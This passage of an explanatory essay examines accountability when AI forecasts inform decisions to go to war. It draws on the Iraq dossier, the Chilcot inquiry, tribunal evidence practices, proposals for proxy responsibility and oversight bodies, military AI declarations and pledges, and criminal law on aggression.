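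2. **Collect estimates before anyone sees the forecast.** Each adviser reads the same evidence and writes down a probability. The leader writes down what they would do at 30%, 60% and 90%. This takes half a day.
3. **Compare the estimates with the forecast.** Suppose four advisers gave 40%, 50%, 55% and 75%, an average of 55%, and the machine gives 70%. If the machine used fuel records that the advisers had not seen, they should study the records and estimate again instead of averaging.
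4. **Ask for a forecast for each action.** The list includes talks and quiet defensive preparation as well as waiting, mobilising and striking.
5. **Hear the best case against the favoured option.** Someone who really disagrees presents it, with access to the full assessment.
6. **Ask what the government could learn, and when.** If new images on Thursday could change the decision, the leader needs a strong reason to act on Wednesday.
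7. **Decide, and explain the decision aloud.** The leader gives reasons without reading from a machine's summary, then sets a date for review and a rule for standing down.

The fourth step might produce the figures below. They use the earlier illustrative losses: 100 from an attack on an unprepared country, 70 from an attack on a prepared one, and 60 from a first strike.

| Choice | Chance of attack | Expected harm |
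|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 70 |
| Mobilise openly | 85% | 59.5 |
| Prepare quietly | 65% | 45.5 |
| Prepare quietly and hold talks | 55% | 38.5 |
| Strike first | War is certain | 60 |

Open mobilisation looks hardly better than a strike because it provokes the rival. Quiet preparation with talks is much better than either. A strike would do less expected harm only if the forecast for quiet preparation with talks were more than about 31 percentage points too low, even without counting the people the strike would kill in the rival country. The leader can therefore choose preparation and talks without knowing whether the true chance of attack is 55% or 80%.

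If the warning time were six hours instead of two weeks, the advisers could still write down their estimates in ten minutes and ask for a forecast for each action. They would have to skip most of the checking, which would leave a much weaker case for any action that the government could not reverse the next day.

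## Institutions and laws that decide who answers

A leader can follow every step of a good procedure and still start a wrongful war, or skip steps and later claim to have followed them. Someone who was not involved in the decision then has to work out what happened. Britain made one of the fullest attempts to do this after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although AI played no part in the decision to invade.

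### How doubts about Iraq disappeared

In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves the assessments that British ministers receive, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier on those weapons. The prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier included a claim that Iraq could use some of these within 45 minutes of an order, but omitted that the claim probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

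American officials similarly left out many phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" when they published a version of their classified October 2002 estimate. This made opinions read like facts.

After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Some informants had lied, but much of the false certainty came from ordinary editing, like that of the aide who cut the range and the warning from the leader's slide.

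### What the Chilcot inquiry could reconstruct

In 2009 the government set up an inquiry under John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. It lasted seven years, heard about 150 witnesses and examined some 150,000 documents. It could not compel anyone to appear and did not hear evidence on oath, so it depended heavily on the documents. By comparing the committee's assessments with Blair's foreword, the inquiry could show that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". It also published a note of July 2002 in which Blair told President Bush, "I will be with you, whatever", eight months before Parliament voted on the war. (Blair denied that this was an unconditional promise.)

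In March 2003 the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, needed Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches of its duty to disarm, because the legal case for war depended on it. Blair's office confirmed it the next day. The documents don't show what evidence Blair relied on, and the inquiry never established it, though it questioned him twice.

The inquiry's findings had few consequences for the people who decided to go to war. Blair had won an election in 2005 and left office in 2007. The inquiry took no view on whether the war was lawful. In November 2016 the House of Commons voted by 439 to 70 against a motion for a further investigation of Blair's statements, and in 2017 the High Court blocked a private prosecution because English law has no crime of aggression. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee when the government published the dossier, went on to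 head MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Robin Cook, a cabinet minister, and Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a government lawyer, did resign, but because they opposed the war.

Britain got a thorough explanation, but it came thirteen years late and led to almost no penalties. Relying on an AI forecast would mainly make such an explanation harder to obtain. Better records could make it easier, but they would not give an inquiry the power to punish anyone.

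### What an inquiry into an AI forecast would need

Imagine that the leader in the two-week case strikes first on the 70% forecast, the war goes badly, and an inquiry opens five years later. Minutes and memoranda would no longer be enough. The inquiry would also need these records:

| Record | A question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Was this the system that staff had tested? |
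| Inputs, with their dates and sources | Did the model use an old list of barracks? |
| All outputs, including unused ones | Did staff pick the most alarming figure? |
| Prompts | Did someone ask *whether* the rival would attack, or *how*? |
| Warnings attached to the output | Did staff know that nobody had tested the system on such a crisis? |
| Edits by staff | Who cut the range of 35% to 85%? |
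| The leader's stated reasons | Why was 70% enough? |

The prompts and unused outputs matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If one run in five produces a forecast above 65%, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such forecast (1 − 0.8⁵). The leader would see one number on a slide and could learn only from the log that the official had asked five times.

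If the original model were preserved, investigators could rerun it without some of the data, such as the fuel shipments, to see which inputs affected the forecast. Analysts could have done the same before the war. Chilcot could not run such a test because committee members cannot forget a report and repeat their discussion without it. An AI forecast could therefore be easier to investigate than a human one in this respect, although a rerun would not show whether the model had weighted its inputs sensibly. Investigators would lose this advantage if the vendor had replaced the model without keeping a copy.

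Governments have to secure these records in advance, because a vendor whose forecast has contributed to a disastrous war has little reason to help. In the policy briefs collected by Erskine, Ashley Deeks recommends that defence departments sign contracts that give them a clear view of a system's data, training and limits, and that they commit to transparent reviews of AI errors, perhaps modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, notes in the same collection that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine the data behind the language models they buy.

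Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability. A perfect log could show how the 70% figure reached the slide, but it would not contain the leader's reasons for acting on it. The easiest way to preserve those reasons is for the leader to write and sign a half-page statement before giving the order. A leader who expects investigators to read the statement may write it with them in mind, but even a self-serving statement would commit the leader to one set of reasons, which investigators could compare with the rest of the record.

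### Judging without the records

Erskine and Miller explain that governments normally document their deliberations about war, and citizens later use the documents to hold leaders to account. The Truman Library, for instance, has more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. An AI model leaves no comparable account of its reasoning. Many people respond by demanding more transparent AI. For cases where records are missing or nobody can interpret them, Logan looks instead to international criminal courts, which regularly decide who did what without complete records.

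Logan's example is the tribunal the United Nations set up in 1993 to try crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Its judges had to assess DNA analysis and satellite images, although they were not experts in either. She draws three practices from their judgments.

**Corroboration** means checking a claim against other kinds of evidence. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, survivors described mass executions. Shell casings, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts. The judges did not have to treat the forensic science as infallible, because it agreed with the survivors' testimony.

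**Contestability** lets the other side challenge the evidence. In the case of Vujadin Popović and others, defence experts disputed the DNA matching and the qualifications of the people who did it. The judges concluded that the challenge had only strengthened the evidence.

**Authentication** establishes where evidence came from. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had obtained them. Zdravko Tolimir's lawyers objected, but the judges admitted the images because they trusted the source. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon excluded documents from WikiLeaks because it could not verify them.

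An inquiry into the 70% forecast could use all three. It could compare the forecast with intercepts and witness accounts from the same week. It could ask rival experts to run other systems on whatever data survived, to see whether a competent forecast would have been 70% or 40%. And it could trace who held the training data and who altered it.

This seems a workable way to establish what a leader knew, but it is less useful for deciding whether the forecast was right. The tribunal's judges had buried bodies as evidence, whereas a first strike destroys the evidence of what the rival would have done.

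The satellite images are also an awkward precedent, since the judges trusted the United States partly because it was not on trial. A government defending its own war would be vouching for evidence about itself. Logan recognises a similar problem with companies, which could invoke trade secrets to stop experts from challenging their models.

AI is making digital evidence less trustworthy. Irving and Keator (2025), in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, describe a meeting in The Hague where lawyers and technologists discussed what cheap, widely available generative AI means for criminal cases. They write of an "epistemic crisis", in which courts may find it hard to know what is real. An intercepted order to invade would be good evidence for a forecast of invasion, but a government that wanted to justify a war could now forge one more easily.

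A government might also keep fewer records if it knew that investigators could manage without them. Another courtroom rule could remedy this. In many legal systems, judges may assume that a party who destroyed evidence did so because it was damaging. If the log of the 70% forecast has vanished, the inquiry could presume that it contained a warning unless the government proves otherwise.

### A person who answers for the machine

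Records and rules of evidence help investigators find fault after a war. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht accepts that AI can leave a responsibility gap and proposes deciding beforehand who must answer for the machine. Under "proxy responsibility", someone takes responsibility for the decisions of another person or machine that cannot bear it. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, starts from the view that lethal violence is ethically unacceptable if nobody can be blamed for wrongdoing.

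Sienknecht's proposal, in Erskine's collection, depends on a new institution, an AI oversight body. She describes it as a department of state where the political, military, legal and economic systems meet. It would sit within the military but have strong links to the other systems. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, developers, integrators and decision-makers. It would advise on decisions about war and provide a form of democratic oversight, but would not make those decisions itself.

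In the two-week case, one senior member of the body might accept responsibility for the forecasting system's output long before the crisis. That officer would have the right to see the data, order tests and refuse to release a forecast. When the system gives a 70% chance of attack, the officer would check the forecast and tell the leader in person how reliable it is. If the forecast later proved to have relied on an old list of barracks, the officer would have to explain why nobody noticed. The leader would still have to explain why a 70% chance justified a strike.

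Accepting a title cannot make an innocent person deserve blame, any more than a navy's rule about captains can. But someone who accepts a duty to check can be at fault for failing to do it well. An officer whose job was to look for errors that add up would have made a serious mistake by missing the three small ones that raised the earlier forecast from 40% to 70%. Proxy responsibility therefore helps most in the case where a gap in moral responsibility was hardest to rule out.

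### A scapegoat, or another hand

The officer could become a scapegoat. A leader could say that the oversight body had approved the forecast, much as Israel's defence minister could point to his generals' advice after the 1973 war. If the officer had forty assessments to sign that day, the body would have created a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

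The arrangement is fair only if the officer takes the job freely and has enough time, access and authority to do it. One useful test is whether the officer has ever refused to release a forecast and kept the job. The law that creates the body should also state that its approval does not reduce the leader's responsibility. Erskine recommends an explicit statement of this kind for decision-support systems in general.

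The other objection is that the body adds another group to the many already involved in a forecast. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), an article on AI committees in ordinary organisations, observes that committees deliberate and recommend but seldom own the risk. Their members usually have other full-time duties, so overseeing AI becomes one task among many. The same concerns apply to Sienknecht's body, which would be advisory and draw its members from at least seven groups. Some of those members would be the developers and decision-makers whose work it was meant to examine.

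Naming a single officer avoids part of this problem, because that officer is then responsible and the committee only advises. Developers could give evidence to the committee without voting on whether their own system was fit to use. Placing the committee inside the military is harder to defend, since an officer who depends on generals for promotion may not want to withhold a forecast that the generals like. Sienknecht's proposal would be stronger if the officer also reported to parliament.

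### Osoba's smaller proposal

Osonde Osoba, who also contributed to Erskine's project, would begin with a minimal governance standard for defence, adapted from private companies' practices. Osoba thinks that technical explanations of opaque models will not solve the problem of accountability, and that modest rules and routines might do more by getting people used to answering for how they use AI. These would include regular exercises in which a red team looks for blind spots the software has introduced. For strategic forecasts, the standard might require a list of the systems in use, each with an owner and test results, and a place to report errors.

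Osoba acknowledges the drawback of slow governance with a hypothetical case in which a state takes longer to decide and so becomes less able to deter an attack. If a rival's troops could reach the capital in 24 hours and approval of a forecast took 36, the rival might plan around the delay. This is a good reason to do most of the work in peacetime. Testing a system in advance doesn't delay decisions during a crisis, and a computer can save a log automatically, so only the final check of a particular forecast has to take place under pressure.

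The standard costs less than an oversight body and could survive under a government with no interest in philosophy. But Britain's well-established procedures for assessing intelligence did not keep the phrase "beyond doubt" out of the foreword to the government's 2002 Iraq dossier. Someone must have the power to stop a document or forecast, and must expect to answer for letting it through.

### What the current rules cover

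No treaty governs the use of AI in decisions to go to war. In January 2026, Erskine and Miller called this a regulatory blind spot because states have concentrated on weapons and hardly discussed the software that might help them decide whether to use force. The main rules and pledges differ in how directly they address this use of AI.

| Rule or pledge | Force | Does it reach a forecast that informs a decision for war? |
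|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding within the Pentagon | No, it covers weapon systems |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Barely |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Voluntary | Partly |
| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Asked for views and a report | It opened the subject but set no limits |
| Nuclear pledges | Political promises | Only where nuclear use is at issue |

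Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons before the Pentagon develops or fields them. The directive does not apply to a program that estimates a 70% chance of attack for the president, because the program is not a weapon. It is slightly absurd that software that helps to start a war may not need the senior review that may be required for software that picks out one tank for a missile.

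The US-led Political Declaration had 51 signatories by November 2023. Erskine and Miller read it as a document about weapons, and its provision on legal reviews mentions only the law on the conduct of war. Their reading is a little strict, because the declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications" that are not weapons. Forecasting an invasion could count as one, but the text does not mention decisions to begin a war.

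Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported. The Blueprint refers to intelligence and to the UN Charter, and it lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. A forecasting system could fall under any of these headings, so the Blueprint comes closer to the subject than the other general agreements do, although it is mostly aspirational. Support had fallen by the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

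GC REAIM, an independent commission connected to the summits, published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The report's conclusions are the commissioners' alone, and no state has to follow them.

In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resulting June 2025 report included recommendations from Erskine's project on AI in decisions to go to war. In late 2025 the General Assembly provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. Such discussions are useful, but they do not oblige governments to keep a log or name an officer.

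An article in War on the Rocks argues that rules limited to operational military use will not cover the intelligence agencies, which already rely on AI to collect and analyse data. It also reports an objection from Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises described earlier. Payne argues that the most responsible course may sometimes be to do no more than the law already requires, because a rival could gain a decisive advantage from AI. This is a serious objection to a rule that slows down air defence, but a weak one to a rule that a government must save its prompts.

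The rules that come closest to governing strategic forecasts are domestic standards for intelligence analysis, such as the American directive that requires analysts to state their assumptions. These standards apply to the people who write a forecast but not to the leader who acts on it.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

States have made their strongest commitments to human control in the area of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use them. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that control. The Blueprint for Action contains a similar commitment.

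The American version promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing," the pledge could cover a forecast that a rival is about to launch as well as the order to fire back. But an official who spends ten seconds approving the forecast would satisfy the pledge. Erskine and Miller argue that a human in the loop is not enough, because a leader might simply endorse a recommendation they cannot understand or check.

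These are also promises rather than treaties, so a later government can abandon them. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of the pledges applies to the leader in the two-week case who is considering a conventional strike, even if the rival might respond with nuclear weapons.

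### What criminal law can reach

A state may owe reparations for a mistaken war, but punishing a person requires criminal law. Most of the legal work on AI concerns crimes committed during a war. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes*, for example, covers how existing rules on individual responsibility might apply to atrocities.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be held criminally responsible for crimes committed by subordinates. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges extend this doctrine by treating an AI decision-support system, such as Israel's Lavender, as a "digital subordinate". Under this proposal, a commander who kept using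 a system despite knowing that it often mistook shelters for weapons stores would be liable much as if a careless lieutenant had picked the targets.

The analogy works for prevention, since a commander can switch a system off or order more checks, but not for punishment, because nobody can court-martial software. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders in some cases. That is hard to justify for a developer who has no say over how an army uses the product.

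Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal uses accessory liability and treats the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator". People would be liable if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful results more likely. Scharf and Bazzy prefer both proposals to strict liability, which would convict people regardless of fault, and think courts can adopt both without new treaties.

Neither approach would make a leader guilty simply for starting a war on a bad forecast. Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, such as deliberately killing civilians. If a leader launches an unjustified war and the troops obey every rule on how to fight it, there are no such crimes for the leader to answer for.

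The relevant offence is the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, only people able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. This covers the leader but not the analyst, the integrator or the vendor, even one who deliberately exaggerated the forecast. The use of force must also be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, which tends to exclude cases where lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the force was lawful.

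An AI forecast might make a conviction less likely, because the prosecution must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the attack a manifest violation. A leader who sincerely believed that an invasion was hours away, because a well-tested system gave it a 95% chance, may not have known those facts. A log could defeat that defence by showing that staff had asked the system the same question five times, or that the leader had read a warning about the data. Good records therefore protect honest leaders, but some leaders will not want them, presumably in part because they also expose dishonesty.

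*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recounts how the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller answers the complaint that autonomous weapons leave nobody criminally responsible. He points out that soldiers who kill civilians through an honest mistake also commonly escape conviction. The same is true of leaders. Nobody was criminally punished for the decision to invade Iraq, which was based on intelligence produced entirely by people.

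Limits on jurisdiction also make leaders hard to prosecute. The International Criminal Court has been able to try aggression only since July 2018. It cannot try nationals of states outside its treaty for that crime unless the Security Council refers the case, and those states include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Because of this limit, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in 2025 to create a special tribunal for Russia's aggression. No international court has convicted anyone of starting a war since the trials after the Second World War.

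### Secrecy

Legislatures and courts can judge a decision only if they can see how a leader made it. Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box" because the model is opaque to the officials who use it, and secrecy hides what those officials do from everyone else. A more transparent model would help officials understand it but would not remove the secrecy.

Even without AI, a legislature may see little of the advice behind a decision to go to war. In March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Goldsmith gave Blair a long written opinion that set out arguments on both sides of the legal question. The cabinet and Parliament saw only a short statement that the war would be lawful, and the House of Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149. A modern parliament might similarly see only the statement "our systems assess that an attack is likely", without the range, the warning or the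 other four runs.

Courts are often reluctant to review leaders' decisions about war and national security. In December 2002, campaigners asked the High Court in London whether the existing UN resolution authorised an invasion of Iraq. The judges declined to rule, partly because an answer could harm Britain's foreign relations. In the United States, the government can ask judges to exclude evidence that contains state secrets.

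*Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) argues that drones and military AI create real opportunities to collect evidence, but may also discourage states from sharing it and complicate its use in court. Courts may therefore end up with less evidence even if more is collected. A government would have an especially strong reason to withhold the log of a strategic forecast, because it would show which of the rival's telephones the government was tapping and how an adversary could fool the system in future.

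Some secrecy is therefore legitimate, and a government could accept scrutiny without publishing the log. The American War Powers Resolution already requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A legislature could also require the government to state whether an AI forecast informed the decision, and to let a small committee with security clearance read the full record. It could also ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on the day of the decision. This is a short code, calculated from the files, that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a single figure. An inquiry ten years later could then check whether anyone had altered the files, but not whether staff had left something out before taking the fingerprint.
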